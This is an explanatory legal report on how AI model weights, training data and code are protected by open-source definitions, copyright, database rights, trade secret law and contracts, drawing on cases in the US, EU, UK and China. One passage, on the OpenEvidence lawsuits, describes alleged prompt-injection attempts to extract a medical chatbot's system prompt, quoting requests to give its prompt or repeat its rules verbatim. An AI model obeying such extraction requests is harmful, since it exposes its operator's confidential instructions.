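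Critics thought the OSI had lowered the standard so that some existing models would qualify. In *Open Source AI Definition Erodes the Meaning of “Open Source”*, Kühn (2024), who works for the Software Freedom Conservancy, a free software charity, objected that the public cannot reproduce a model without its training sets. He considers openly licensed training sets the ideal form for making changes. But he concedes that a table of numbers made by very lossy compression of data is a much harder case than a compiled program and its source, and he expects a good answer to take at least a decade.

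The Free Software Foundation (FSF), which publishes the GPL, has a similar view. In its slides for the 2025 FOSDEM conference, it says that the parts of a model that are not software have no equivalent of source code. It still thinks users should get the training data, so that they can retrain the model from scratch as well as fine-tune it. The FSF accepts that a developer may have good moral reasons to withhold medical records. FOSS Force (2025) reports that the FSF would still call the resulting application nonfree, though using it to diagnose disease might be excusable.

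Debian's volunteers tried to make a rule on this question. In April 2025 Mo Zhou proposed, in Debian's *General Resolution* (2025), to keep models out of the main software collection if they came without their original training data or program. The proposal was awkward for a backgammon program that Debian already distributed, because its neural network weights had no source code in this sense. Russ Allbery, the package's former maintainer, admitted to not having thought much about the issue.

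Mahinovs (2025), in *Draft*, made a counter-proposal that treated the description of the training data as the real source and the data itself as an intermediate product, like the temporary files a compiler leaves behind. A model that was too expensive to rebuild would qualify only if people could modify the trained version directly. Stoutner (2025), in *Re*, replied that training data is "one of the preferred forms of modification", which fits what engineers do better than either proposal. Zhou withdrew the original proposal in May 2025, so Debian had no new rule.

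On May 29, 2026, the G7 digital ministers agreed on four non-binding labels for released AI models. G7 (2026), which sets them out, acknowledges that the meaning of open source AI "remains contested". "Weights available" and "open weights" both cover a model released with the code to run it, and differ in whether the licence restricts use. "Open source AI" adds the training code, and "open source AI with open data" also adds all the training data.

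The OSI helped draft them, although its director had told a conference the year before that open source is a threshold and not a spectrum, according to *Report from OSS EU 2025 and AI_dev* (2025). The ministers were stricter than the OSI on training data. A developer who wants the third label may withhold it only when sharing it is legally or technically impossible (Open Source Initiative, 2026). In an April 2026 post quoted in Slashdot's *Free Software Foundation Says 'Responsible AI' Licenses Which Restrict Harmful Uses*, the FSF still listed complete training inputs among the things users need. The OSI has started a two-year fellowship to look for a consensus and called a meeting on the definition for October 21, 2026.

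Few commercial developers come close to meeting the stricter labels. RedMonk's *The G7 on Open Source vs Open Weights* (2026) looked at 40 models whose weights anyone could download. Half had restrictive licences and half had open source licences, but none came with enough training code to count as open source AI. Mozilla checked sixteen notable releases in August 2026 and found that none included the data description the OSI asks for. Exceptions include OLMo, Pythia and a Swiss public model released with its data and training code, but RedMonk did not consider OLMo and Pythia competitive with the models in its sample. Developers who release their weights evidently still see a reason to withhold their training data and code, perhaps a commercial one or a fear of lawsuits over what the data contain.

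### What a holder can do

The table compares the forms in practical terms for a holder who has a compiler or inference software and enough computing power. It does not cover whether the law would allow each use.

| | Source code | Compiled program | Weights alone | Weights with training code and data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run | Yes, after compiling | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Copy | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, though the data may be enormous |
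| Adapt | Yes, by editing | Small changes by hand, larger ones after decompiling | Yes, by fine-tuning | Yes, by fine-tuning or by changing the data and retraining |
| Understand | Mostly, by reading | Partly, by decompiling | Very little, mainly by testing | Somewhat more, by checking what the model learned from |
| Rebuild from scratch | Yes, cheaply | Only after reconstructing the source | No | Roughly, for the price of a full training run |
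| Make the next version | Yes | Only after reconstructing the source | Only by building on the existing weights | Yes, with the money and staff to train it |

A firm that ships a compiled program keeps the source code its programmers work in. AI tools have made it easier for outsiders to reconstruct that code, but until someone does, only the firm can easily repair or extend the program. A developer that publishes weights gives up this advantage immediately, because customers and competitors can run the model, fine-tune it for their own purposes and sell the result if the licence allows it or isn't enforced.

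The developer still has the data, the training code and the staff's knowledge of how to make them work, all of which it can use to build its next model, but these don't stop others from using the current one. The weights are also usually more expensive to give away than the source code. The Leaflet's *The Heart of AI is Not the Code; It is the Weights* describes the source code of a large language model as often unremarkable and the weights as the largest single investment in building it.

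For a developer that wants to stay in control of its product, hosting a model is closer to guarding source code than publishing the weights is. Customers of a hosted model never receive the weights, and they can fine-tune the model only if the developer offers that as a service. The developer alone can repair the model, extend it or train a successor from it. Publishing weights may look like shipping a program without its source, since in both cases the customer gets a file that runs but cannot be read.

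The comparison with source code is still imperfect, because a thief gains different things from each. Stolen source code gives a rival the program and shows how its makers designed it, so the rival can keep developing it as they would. Stolen weights give the rival a working model without the cost of training it. The rival can fine-tune that model for years, but would have to work out for itself how to train a better one from scratch.

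## Working out what copyright covers

A rival who obtains a model's files can copy them exactly, and copyright works best against exact copying. But the developer's protection depends on which files the rival took. The developer may have a strong claim to the training code, a narrow one to the dataset and possibly none to the weights, even though the weights may have cost the most to produce.

### The code and the training data

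Inference software and training code can qualify for copyright like any other program, as long as people wrote them. But as with RC4, a rival who reads leaked training code can write a new program that uses the same method without infringing copyright, although the rival may have broken trade secret law.

Code written by AI is harder to protect by copyright. Since 2023 the US Copyright Office has told applicants to disclose AI-generated material in a work and disclaim it, so that the registration covers only what people contributed. If a developer's engineers use a model to write most of the training code, the developer may have no copyright in much of it.

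Copyright in the inference software is of little practical use, because someone who has the weights can run them with a different program. If a developer made its weights incompatible with other software, users could work out the format and write a compatible program. Henderson and Lemley think these users could rely on *Google v. Oracle* (2021), in which the Supreme Court held that Google's copying of part of the Java programming interface for Android was fair use.

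Copyright in training data can cover the individual items or the collection as a whole. Developers scrape most of their data from the internet, so other people usually own the items, though a developer can own drawings or recordings it commissions. In the United States, copyright in a collection requires some creativity in choosing or arranging its contents. The Supreme Court held in *Feist v. Rural Telephone* (1991) that an ordinary telephone directory had none, however much work went into it. The courier's delivery log, which lists every trip by date, would fail for the same reason, and so, according to Henderson and Lemley, would a dataset that contains everything a program could scrape. Careful filtering by people might qualify, but the copyright would then cover only their selection, not the data.

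An appeal court in Beijing also refused copyright in a dataset, but still found for its owner, because a competitor had competed unfairly by ignoring the open source terms attached to the data. *人工智能（AI）创新的商业秘密保护* (吴 and 郑, 2026), a note on Chinese trade secret cases from the law firm Han Kun, describes the dispute. The owner had collected 1,505 hours of spoken Mandarin, and the competitor offered 200 hours of it for download to attract users to its own site.

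### The model's answers

Developers have little claim to what their models produce, and most don't try to make one. OpenAI's terms, for example, assign the user any rights OpenAI has in an answer, though often there are none. The Copyright Office gives the example of a user who asks for a poem about copyright law in the style of Shakespeare. The model determines the rhymes, words and structure, so the user is like a customer instructing a commissioned artist and isn't the author. The model can't be the author either, because it isn't a person.

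In March 2025 a federal appeals court confirmed in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* that an author must be human. Stephen Thaler had named a machine as the only author of a picture, so the court did not have to decide how much a person using a machine must contribute to count as an author.

Chinese courts have been more generous to users. 北京互联网法院's *涉人工智能典型案例* (2025), a casebook from the Beijing Internet Court, describes a man who used the image model Stable Diffusion to make a photographic portrait of a young woman at dusk. He had chosen the model, written prompts for what should and should not appear, and adjusted the settings. The court held that the picture was protected because it reflected his choices. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *Intellectual Property 2026* that courts became stricter in late 2025. The Beijing court rejected a claim from a user who could not produce full records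 of how the image was made, and a Shanghai court treated a list-like prompt as a mere idea.

Under these rulings, any copyright in a model's answers belongs to the user. The developer therefore has no copyright in the answers to enforce when a rival trains a model on them.

### Why the weights may have no author

Henderson and Lemley give two reasons why copyright probably does not cover weights in most cases. Either alone would rule out protection, so a developer claiming copyright has to rebut both.

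One question is whether model weights have a human author. The Copyright Office requires a person to have had creative control over a work and to have "actually formed" its traditional elements. The courier's programmer decided that the formula should have three weights, but nobody decided that c should be 5.2. Henderson and Lemley think developers are at least as far removed from the result as a user who writes a prompt. A developer can give a model a political viewpoint by training it on suitable texts, but does not choose the numbers that produce that viewpoint.

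The other reason is that weights are functional. The American rule that copyright does not cover a procedure or method of operation goes back to *Baker v. Selden* (1879), in which the Supreme Court held that copyright in a book about bookkeeping did not extend to the bookkeeping system it explained. The courier's file contains 3.1 because that number makes the estimates accurate, and it doesn't express anything to a reader. Even if a court accepted that the courier was the author of the weights, the court could still treat them as a method for turning distances and stops into minutes.

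Compiled programs seem to contradict both reasons. They are functional too, and no programmer chooses their individual bytes, yet the court in *Apple v. Franklin* held that copyright protects them. In many later cases that software owners lost, the rival had copied an interface or some other functional element and written the rest. But someone who takes a weight file copies all of it, as Franklin did with Apple's programs.

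Henderson and Lemley answer that copyright protects a compiled program because it comes from source code that a person wrote. The courier's weight file has no equivalent source text, since the training code contains instructions for adjusting the weights but not their final values.

*Shadow Derivatives*, an essay in the *Texas Law Review*, takes the firmer view that copyright law excludes weights deliberately, to keep useful knowledge open to competitors, rather than through a gap or ambiguity. The general principle is well established, but no American court has applied it to a developer's claim over its own weights. The essay cites *Bartz v. Anthropic* (2025) in support, but that ruling was about whether a developer could train on other people's books, not whether it owned the result. Meta sent copyright notices when its Llama weights leaked in 2023, but no court tested them. Copyright protection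 for weights in the United States is therefore probably weak, but the question is not settled.

### What a developer could argue

A developer could argue that weights fit the statutory definition of a computer program that helped Apple against Franklin, which includes instructions that a computer uses indirectly. A court might accept this because inference software uses weights to produce an answer. But copyright would also require the weights to be somebody's original work.

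To argue that it is the author of a model's weights, a developer could compare itself to a photographer. In 1884 the Supreme Court upheld copyright in a portrait of Oscar Wilde, even though a camera had made the image, because the photographer had chosen the pose, costume and lighting. Developers also make choices before training, and some are matters of taste, such as which writers a model learns from or how it should address people. But nobody can see that taste in the weights the way they can see Wilde's pose in the photograph. The comparison is most persuasive for a small model that people shaped closely, for instance by drawing the training pictures themselves.

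The developer has a better answer on function. Suppose a model multiplies the distance by one weight and then by another. The pairs 2 and 3, 3 and 2, and 1 and 6 all give the same estimates. Large models have far more of these interchangeable combinations, and two training runs that start from different random numbers normally end with different weights. The developer could therefore argue that the model's function did not dictate these particular numbers. The court in *Apple v. Franklin* reasoned similarly that Apple's program was protectable expression if other people could write different programs to do the same job. For weights, though, the differences come largely from chance, so the developer would still need to identify a person who chose the numbers.

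To claim copyright in the weights as a compilation of the training data, the developer would first have to show that the dataset was creative enough to have its own copyright. It would then have to show that the weights were substantially similar to the dataset, and the courier's three numbers look nothing like thousands of delivery records. Henderson and Lemley note that in a large model, one training example may have a noticeable effect and another almost none, so the weights may not preserve the selection that made the dataset original.

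### *Douyin v. Yiruike*

A developer in China has won a case about copied weights, but not under copyright law. On June 15, 2020, Douyin, the Chinese counterpart of TikTok, added an effect to its app that turned a user's face into a manga character in real time. Artists had drawn characters by hand to match pictures of real people, and Douyin had trained a model on the pairs. Fifty days after Douyin released the effect, Yiruike released a very similar one in its own app, B612.

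Douyin sued for copyright infringement and unfair competition, asking for more than 5 million yuan. Yiruike said an outside firm had developed its effect independently. 中共北京市委全面依法治市委员会办公室's *科技法治典型案例集*, an official Beijing casebook on technology disputes, describes how the trial court tested that claim. Technical experts compared the pictures the two models produced and found the same overall style, details and even flaws. They then compared the models themselves and found that the architecture, the image resolution, the activation functions (the rules that determine what each unit passes on) and the data in the convolutional layers were highly similar.

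A convolutional layer moves a small grid of weights across a picture to detect features such as edges. The matching weights are stronger evidence of copying than the matching architecture, because competitors often start from the same published design. Two teams that trained separately, on different drawings, would be very unlikely to end up with nearly the same weights. The shared flaws also suggest copying, as the Apple programmer's name on Franklin's disk did.

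The court inferred that Yiruike had used Douyin's model because Yiruike could have had access to the effect, the two models matched, and Yiruike had no adequate records of developing its own. The casebook does not explain how Yiruike got the weights. Real-time effects often run on the phone itself. If Douyin's did, the weights were inside an app that anyone could download and take apart.

The trial court awarded Douyin 1.5 million yuan in damages and 100,000 yuan for costs, and on March 31, 2025 the Beijing Intellectual Property Court dismissed Yiruike's appeal. It relied on Article 2 of China's Anti-Unfair Competition Law, a general clause that requires businesses to act in good faith and follow business ethics. According to the official summary, translated in China IP Law Update's *China’s Supreme People’s Court Releases Typical Cases of Unfair Competition in 2025*, the court reasoned that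 Douyin had invested heavily in the model, which brought it users and income. Yiruike had avoided the cost of drawing the training data and training a model, and had then used the copy to compete for the same users.

The appeal court held that copyright law did not protect the model, according to China IP Law Update's *Beijing Intellectual Property Court*. The official summaries give no reasons, so it is unclear whether Chinese judges share Henderson and Lemley's doubts about authorship, their view of function, or neither.

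Unfair competition was also harder to prove than copyright infringement would have been. A copyright owner mainly has to show that someone copied a protected work. Douyin also had to show its investment, the harm to its business and a breach of business ethics. Because the statute governs how businesses compete, it might not help against a hobbyist who posts stolen weights online for free.

Other Chinese courts are likely to follow the decision. In September 2025 the Supreme People's Court included it in a list of typical cases, which it publishes so that courts decide similar disputes consistently. *Beijing intellectual property court highlights landmark cases to bolster tech innovation* (Cao, 2026) reports that the Beijing court's vice-president, Song Yushui, said in April 2026 that the ruling had filled a regulatory gap. The Beijing casebook also warns against stretching the general clause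 too far. Models that resemble each other because both firms used public research, or because one lawfully improved on the other, should remain legal. A developer in China can therefore expect the courts to help against a competitor who copies its weights directly, but the only appeal ruling on copyright went against the developer.

### The European database right

Copyright in weights faces much the same objections in the European Union as in the United States. Wolters Kluwer considers the objection that weights are functional the hardest to overcome, because the EU's Court of Justice has held that an element is not original if its technical function dictates its form. Several European scholars reject copyright in models for similar reasons, but the Court has not ruled on weights.

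A 1996 EU directive created a separate database right that doesn't require creativity. It goes to a person or company based in the EU that invests substantially in obtaining, checking or presenting the contents of a database. For 15 years, the owner can stop others from extracting or reusing a substantial part of those contents. American and Chinese developers cannot claim this right unless they make the database through a company that qualifies in the EU.

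To use this right, a developer would have to show that a weight file is a database, meaning a collection of independent items that are arranged systematically and can be accessed individually. Software can easily find the 5.2 in the courier's file, but the Court of Justice has said that items must keep their value when separated, and the 5.2 is useless without the formula and the other two weights. Wolters Kluwer relies on a later ruling that a topographical map can be a database if the information taken from it has value for somebody. That ruling helps only a little, because hardly anybody can use one weight taken from a language model the way a cyclist can use the position of one path taken from a map.

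The investment is a bigger problem. In a case about lists of horse races, the Court held that the right rewards investment in finding and collecting existing material, not in creating new material. The courier created the 5.2 through training rather than finding it. Wolters Kluwer suggests that weights restate information in the training data, or even that the numbers existed beforehand and training only selected and organised them. But on that reasoning, the result of almost any calculation would count as existing material, and the Court's distinction would mean very little.

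The database right fits the training data better than the weights, since developers spend money on finding, checking and arranging existing texts and images. No court has yet ruled that the right covers weights. If one did, a developer could also use it against people who fine-tuned its weights and passed on the result, as long as a substantial part of the original remained.

### Computer-generated works in the UK

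The British Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988 treats the person who made the necessary arrangements for a computer-generated literary, dramatic, musical or artistic work as its author if it has no human author. The copyright lasts for 50 years from the end of the year in which the work was made. The Act counts tables and works written in code as literary works, so a developer could argue that its weight file is a literary work and that it made the necessary arrangements by setting up and paying for the training run.

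The difficulty is that a work must be original. In *THJ v. Sheridan* (2023) the Court of Appeal confirmed that this means it must be its author's own intellectual creation, the product of free and creative choices. It is hard to see how a work with no human author could pass that test. British courts have hardly ever had to apply the 1988 rule. In the best-known case, from 2006, a judge treated the designer of a pool video game, not the player, as author of the on-screen images. But that designer had drawn the table and balls and written the program that combined them, work much closer to the result than choosing training data.

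In December 2024 the British government opened a consultation on whether to keep, clarify or abolish the rule. Unless Parliament repeals it, developers can still rely on it in court, though none has yet done so for weights. The rule makes copyright protection for weights less clearly weak in the UK than in the United States, but still not dependable.

### When weights contain other people's works

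Whether anyone owns a model's weights is a separate question from whether those weights contain copies of the works the model was trained on. A memory stick can hold a pirated film without making its owner the film's author, and weights might likewise contain a songwriter's lyrics even if nobody owns the weights.

The question arises because models sometimes memorise texts during training, meaning that the right prompt makes them reproduce a text almost word for word. Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, report that two European courts reached opposite conclusions in November 2025. A Munich court found that OpenAI's model contained copies of song lyrics, while the English High Court held that Stable Diffusion was not itself an infringing copy of photographs from the Getty Images agency. The cases involved different models, kinds of work and statutes,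 so neither result automatically applies in the other country.

American courts have not decided when a model's weights count as a copy of a copyrighted work. Lemley and Cooper expect them to find a copy only where the work is easy to extract from the model. The Copyright Office takes the broader view that anything contained in weights is a fixed copy, though it cites no case in support. Lemley has represented Stability AI, Meta and Anthropic in some of the lawsuits over training, and those companies would prefer the narrower test.

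If a court found that a model's weights contain copies of a protected work, the result could be expensive for the developer. Making the model would then involve copying the work, and so would moving the weights to another server, even if no user ever asked for the text. A developer in the United States might still have a fair use defence, but it would have to cover the weights themselves as well as the training.

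A developer could try to claim copyright in its weights by writing some text, training the model until it memorised the text, and then arguing that anyone who copied the weights had copied the text. Henderson and Lemley doubt that this makes technical sense, and doubt even more that a developer would argue it in court. When the *New York Times* sued OpenAI, the company described its models' reproduction of articles as "highly anomalous" and the result of a bug. If OpenAI later claimed that its weights stored its own writing, the newspaper's lawyers could cite that claim against it.

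## Meeting the conditions of trade secret law and contract

The two main objections to copyright in weights do not apply in trade secret law. A trade secret can be purely functional and, as Written Description points out, needs no human creator. The main American statute, the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 (DTSA), lets owners sue in federal court. A developer suing over a copied weight file has to show that the file was a trade secret and that the defendant wrongfully acquired, disclosed or used it.

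### Whether a weight file qualifies

Besides reasonable secrecy measures, the DTSA requires that the information have economic value because others who could profit from it do not generally know it and cannot readily discover it by proper means. In its note *Understanding AI Distillation In The Trade Secret Context*, the Boston law firm Beck Reed Riden considers that the weights of leading models comfortably meet these conditions, as compiled software has for years.

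The software precedent is less secure than it used to be. Camilla Hrdy, the Rutgers law professor who also wrote the Written Description post, explains in *OpenEvidence v. Pathway* that courts have let firms claim trade secrets in source code even after selling the program widely, because compiled code is hard to decompile. Now that AI agents can rebuild some programs in weeks, sellers may find it harder to argue that buyers cannot readily recover the source code. A developer that hosts its model instead of distributing it avoids this problem.

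To qualify as a trade secret, a model's weights must be valuable because they are secret. A rival that obtained a leading model's weights would save the cost of training, and the developer can prove that cost from its own accounts. But if anyone can download an equally good model for free, the rival gains little, and the developer would struggle to show that its weights meet this condition.

Some weights are also too easy to work out to qualify as trade secrets. Suppose the courier locks away its file but lets customers request estimates online. A customer enters a trip of 0 kilometres with 0 stops and gets 5.2 minutes, which is c. A trip of 1 kilometre with no stops gives 8.3, so a is 3.1, and a trip of 0 kilometres with 1 stop gives 7.1, so b is 1.9. These three ordinary requests reveal the whole model. A court would probably call the weights readily ascertainable, however well the courier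 guarded the file. Nobody can recover all the weights of a large language model this easily.

Reasonable measures do not have to be perfect. A developer can share its weights with employees and a cloud company if they promise confidentiality and the developer controls who has access. However, Hrdy writes in the Written Description post that an owner has arguably not taken reasonable measures if customers can extract the information quickly and cheaply by simple prompting. That is a bigger concern for the instructions a developer gives its chatbot than for the weights.

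Sharing a secret with somebody who owes no duty of confidentiality can end its legal protection. In *Trinidad v. OpenAI* (January 2026), a user without a lawyer claimed that OpenAI had built an agent and other features from "frameworks" she had developed in its public AI tool. Mondaq's *Trinidad v. OpenAI* reports that Judge Jon Tigar dismissed the case permanently because working in the tool meant voluntarily sharing the ideas with OpenAI. OpenAI's terms gave the user ownership of the tool's answers, but owning information does not make it secret. Nor did it matter whether the terms were enforceable, since she had consented to share the ideas either way.

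The ruling does not bind other courts, and Tigar did not consider business accounts that come with a promise of confidentiality. Still, developers run the same risk. An engineer who pastes training code into another company's chatbot through a personal account could weaken the employer's trade secret claim to that code.

### Wrongful acquisition, disclosure or use

Improper means under the DTSA include theft, bribery, misrepresentation, electronic espionage and breach of a duty to maintain secrecy. The Act expressly excludes reverse engineering and independent discovery. Someone who gets a stolen secret second-hand is generally liable only if they knew, or had reason to know, that it was stolen.

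An intruder who copies a weight file clearly uses improper means, and so does an employee who secretly takes it to a new job. Independent discovery of the same weights is unlikely, because another training run would not produce the same numbers. But a competitor can reduce the value of the weights by independently training an equally good model, and it would not be liable to the developer. Protection ends once a secret becomes generally known, even if a thief published it, though the owner can still sue the thief.

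A trade secret claim is harder to win against a company that hires the thief than against the thief. In the summer of 2025, eight engineers and executives left xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, for OpenAI. xAI alleged that two of them, Xuechen Li and Jimmy Fraiture, had taken source code and other confidential material around the time they accepted OpenAI's offers. It sued OpenAI that September.

Judge Rita Lin dismissed the suit on February 24, 2026, but let xAI amend it. As Mondaq's *XAI V. OpenAI* explains, xAI had described what its former employees did before they arrived at OpenAI but not what OpenAI had done. Under California law, merely possessing a secret is not misappropriation. California courts also reject "inevitable disclosure", a doctrine that lets employers in some other states sue on the grounds that a former employee will inevitably use their secrets in a similar new job.

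xAI's second attempt came down to a recruiting presentation in which Li allegedly disclosed techniques used to train the Grok 4 model. xAI argued that a slide marked "confidential" must have told OpenAI's engineers what they were looking at. According to Mondaq's *File First, Pay Later*, Lin found an equally plausible innocent explanation: the engineers could have thought the word referred to Li's promise to keep the recruitment itself private. Even if Li did reveal secrets, OpenAI had only received them, and Lin held that acquiring a secret requires active conduct. She dismissed the case on June 15, this time without permission to amend. A different ruling, she wrote, could expose employers to liability whenever they ask about a candidate's past work, as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026) reports.

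xAI has appealed, according to International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest*. OpenAI asked for about $1 million in legal fees, but the court refused on September 30. Konnath (2026), in *OpenAI Loses $1M Fee Award After Defeating SpaceXAI Suit*, reports that the court thought xAI's claims had fallen short without being objectively specious.

Apple made much more specific allegations when it sued OpenAI in July 2026. It claims that a former engineer kept an Apple laptop and used a login flaw to download dozens of confidential files while working for OpenAI. It also claims that OpenAI's hardware chief asked candidates to bring actual Apple parts to their interviews. If Apple can prove this, OpenAI did more than hear information that candidates volunteered. OpenAI calls the claims false and speculative, and in August it asked the court to dismiss them (Atkins, 2026, *OpenAI Fights To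 Toss Apple's 'Rotten' Trade Secret Theft Suit*).

If a departing engineer takes a weight file to a competitor, the developer therefore needs evidence about the competitor as well as the engineer. Messages asking for the file would help, as would logs of a download to the competitor's network.

### Proving that a rival used the secret

If xAI's suit had continued, xAI would have had to show that OpenAI used what the employees took. Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation* predicts that this will be one of the hardest questions in such cases, because a plaintiff cannot easily show that a particular file or method shaped anything inside a large model. The best evidence is usually in the rival's own records, which a plaintiff normally sees only during discovery, when the parties to an American lawsuit exchange evidence. xAI never reached that stage. After the first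 dismissal, it asked for six months to look for more evidence, but the court refused because plaintiffs should investigate before they sue.

It is easier to prove that a rival copied weights than that it copied a training method. Experts can compare two models directly, as they did in the Douyin case. Fine-tuning usually changes weights only a little, so a comparison could probably also expose a copy that had been trained further. But the rival's weights would look nothing like the developer's if it took only the training method and used it on its own data, or if it ran a stolen model in private and trained a new one on its answers. The developer would then need emails, computer logs or a witness to prove its case.

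Even a record of someone sending huge numbers of requests to a hosted model may prove little, because the sender could say it used the answers to check its own model, not to train it. Beck Reed Riden notes that the two activities can look very similar from outside, since both involve sending many structured requests and saving the answers.

### The prosecution of Linwei Ding

Federal law makes it a crime to steal or copy a trade secret, or knowingly possess a stolen one, for the benefit of someone other than its owner, if the person intends or knows that this will harm the owner. Prosecutors do not have to prove that a rival used the secret.

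Linwei Ding joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. Starting in May 2022, he spent about a year copying confidential files to a personal Google Cloud account. According to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*, the files covered Google's AI chips, the software that coordinates thousands of them, and a custom networking component. Information about these systems for training and running models might be useful to a competitor for much longer than the weights of any one model. Meanwhile, Ding was promoting his own company in China. Prosecutors said that he had an intern use his Google identification card to make it look like he was at the office.

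In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted Ding on seven counts of trade secret theft and seven of economic espionage. Economic espionage requires that the thief intend to benefit a foreign government or know that the theft will do so. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* reports that Judge Vince Chhabria overturned the espionage convictions in August because there was insufficient evidence on that point. On September 1, he sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison for the thefts. He also ordered Ding to pay almost $190,000 in restitution.

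Chhabria thought the standard range of zero to six months was too low for what he called a brazen theft. Federal sentencing ranges for theft depend heavily on the financial loss, so someone who stole the weights of a leading model could face a much longer term. Ding is appealing. The State Department sanctioned his business network in October, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

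### Reverse engineering through a chat window

American courts have not settled whether extracting secrets from a hosted model's answers is lawful reverse engineering or improper means. OpenEvidence, the maker of a medical chatbot, filed three lawsuits in 2025 that might have resolved the question.

OpenEvidence let the general public ask two questions a week and gave licensed medical professionals unlimited access. It alleged that Pathway Medical, a Canadian competitor, got unlimited access by using someone else's professional identification number. Pathway then allegedly tried to obtain the system prompt, the chatbot's hidden instructions for how to respond. It allegedly did this through prompt injection, which means writing requests that trick a model into ignoring its instructions.

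OpenEvidence made similar allegations against a second competitor, Doximity. The law firm Steptoe quotes some of the requests to the chatbot in that case. One asked whether the antibiotic bacitracin was a beta lactam and then told the chatbot to give its prompt. Another told it to repeat its rules verbatim. Doximity argued that the prompt could not be secret if any member of the public could ask for it.

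No court ruled on that argument, because OpenEvidence dropped its trade secret claims against Doximity. Doximity bought Pathway, and OpenEvidence moved its complaints about Pathway into the Doximity suit. In January 2026 Judge Richard Stearns allowed claims for computer fraud, breach of contract and unjust enrichment to proceed, along with Doximity's counterclaims for defamation and false advertising. *醫療 AI 數據竊取疑雲落幕 OpenEvidence、Doximity 訴訟和解* (何, 2026) reports that the companies settled in October and asked the court to permanently dismiss all claims and counterclaims.

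The third defendant, Veracity Health, allegedly asked more than 600 carefully chosen questions to build an imitation of the chatbot. OpenEvidence did not claim trade secret theft in that case. Steptoe suggests this may be because any user can observe how a chatbot behaves. That suit was also settled, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence Settles AI Prompt-Hack Suit Against Veracity Health* (2025).

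Hrdy had expected OpenEvidence's first case to look strong initially, but doubted its argument that the terms of use, which described the software as confidential, obliged users to keep its secrets. Hrdy replied that these were standard terms users could not negotiate, so they might be an enforceable contract without creating the kind of duty that an employee owes. OpenEvidence would therefore have to show that Pathway used improper means, and the alleged impersonation would help. On this approach, a customer who signs up honestly and learns from the answers is in a much better position than one who lies to get access. Breaking the terms counts against the customer, but Hrdy leaves open whether it could make otherwise lawful reverse engineering improper.

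Some courts have gone further and held that knowingly breaching terms of use to get information is improper by definition. Beck Reed Riden considers the question open for AI models but sets out the case for the stricter view. On that view, a customer who agrees not to build a competing model and then collects answers to build one is not an independent buyer examining a product. The developer also chose not to release what the customer is trying to reconstruct, since it offered only hosted access.

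Developers can also cite *Compulife v. Newman* (2020). Compulife ran a website where anyone could get life insurance quotes, and the defendants used a bot to collect more than 43 million quotes in four days. Each quote was public, but the appeals court held that taking so many by machine could still be improper. It compared the bot to the aerial photography in a 1970 case, in which photographers flew over an unfinished chemical plant to learn its owner's secret process. In 2024 the same court upheld a finding that the defendants had misappropriated Compulife's trade secret.

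*Compulife* applies only loosely to language models. The secret in that case was a database, and every quote the bot collected was a piece of it. Someone who collects a language model's answers does not normally get any of its weights, so the developer would have to persuade a court that the abilities visible in those answers are themselves a secret, even though it sells access to them.

Hrdy's approach to standard terms also fits the DTSA better than the view that any knowing breach is improper. The Act's list of improper means includes breach of a duty to maintain secrecy, which is different from breach of a promise not to reverse engineer. In *Kewanee*, the Supreme Court relied on the freedom to reverse engineer. If a clause that every customer must accept could remove that freedom, a firm could get much of a patent's protection without publishing its invention. A customer who lies to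 get access has a weaker defence, because the Act lists misrepresentation as improper means.

### Differences in the European Union

The EU's 2016 trade secrets directive, which member states apply through their own laws, defines a trade secret in almost the same way. Its definition of wrongful acquisition is broader, because it covers unauthorised access and copying as well as any other conduct contrary to honest commercial practices. That standard is nearly as open-ended as the general clause that Douyin relied on in China.

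The directive also lets an owner act against "infringing goods", meaning goods whose design or functioning benefits significantly from a stolen secret, if the seller knew or should have known about the theft. This might help a developer whose rival used a stolen training method to produce different weights. The developer would still have to prove the significant benefit, and a court might not treat a hosted model as goods.

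A contractual ban on reverse engineering may have more legal effect in Europe. The directive allows people to study and test a product if it is available to the public, or if they lawfully possess it and no valid duty restricts them. Its preamble says reverse engineering is lawful "except when otherwise contractually agreed". A developer could cite this against a customer who accepted such a ban. The customer could answer that a chatbot anyone can sign up for is available to the public, so the restriction does not apply.

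Steptoe explains that the AI Act also requires developers that offer general-purpose models in the EU to keep technical documentation on training and testing for the authorities and to prepare a summary of the training content. These duties make it harder to keep training methods and data completely secret, but they do not require a developer to publish its weights.

### Whom terms of use and licences bind

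A developer that cannot prove a trade secret may still be able to sue for breach of contract, as OpenEvidence did after dropping its trade secret claims. The developer must show that the customer agreed to the terms, which is easiest when the customer had to click a button beside a clear notice before using the model. American courts are more reluctant to enforce terms that a website only links to at the bottom of a page.

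People who never agreed to the contract are a bigger problem. Suppose a customer publishes a million of a model's answers online and someone else trains a new model on them. The customer may have broken the terms, but the other person never accepted them. Beck Reed Riden describes a startup that builds a product on a freely downloadable model and later learns that somebody trained that model on a hosted model's answers in breach of the terms. The startup has no contract with the hosted model's developer. Trade secret law would apply only if the answers revealed a trade secret and the startup knew, or had reason to know, that someone had obtained it improperly.

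Licences for open weights have the same gap, but the GPL, which covers source code, avoids it by relying on copyright. A person who distributes a GPL program and ignores the licence's conditions can be liable for infringement without ever having agreed to a contract. In 2008 a federal appeals court confirmed, in a case about software for controlling model trains, that owners can enforce open source conditions through copyright.

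If nobody holds copyright in a set of weights, a person who downloads them needs no permission, so the licence can bind that person only as a contract. A developer can make people accept the licence before they download the weights, but if one of them uploads the weights to another site, people who download them there haven't accepted it. The developer cannot rely on trade secret law either, because it published the weights itself.

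### When federal copyright law overrides the terms

Terms may fail even against a customer who accepted them. Contracts in the United States are mainly a matter of state law, and the federal Copyright Act overrides, or "preempts", state-law rights that are equivalent to copyright. Henderson and Lemley argue that preemption puts many AI developers' terms in doubt, because the developers probably have no copyright in the weights or answers that the terms restrict. Federal law leaves such material free to copy, so a developer that uses standard terms to forbid copying it would be creating a kind of private copyright.

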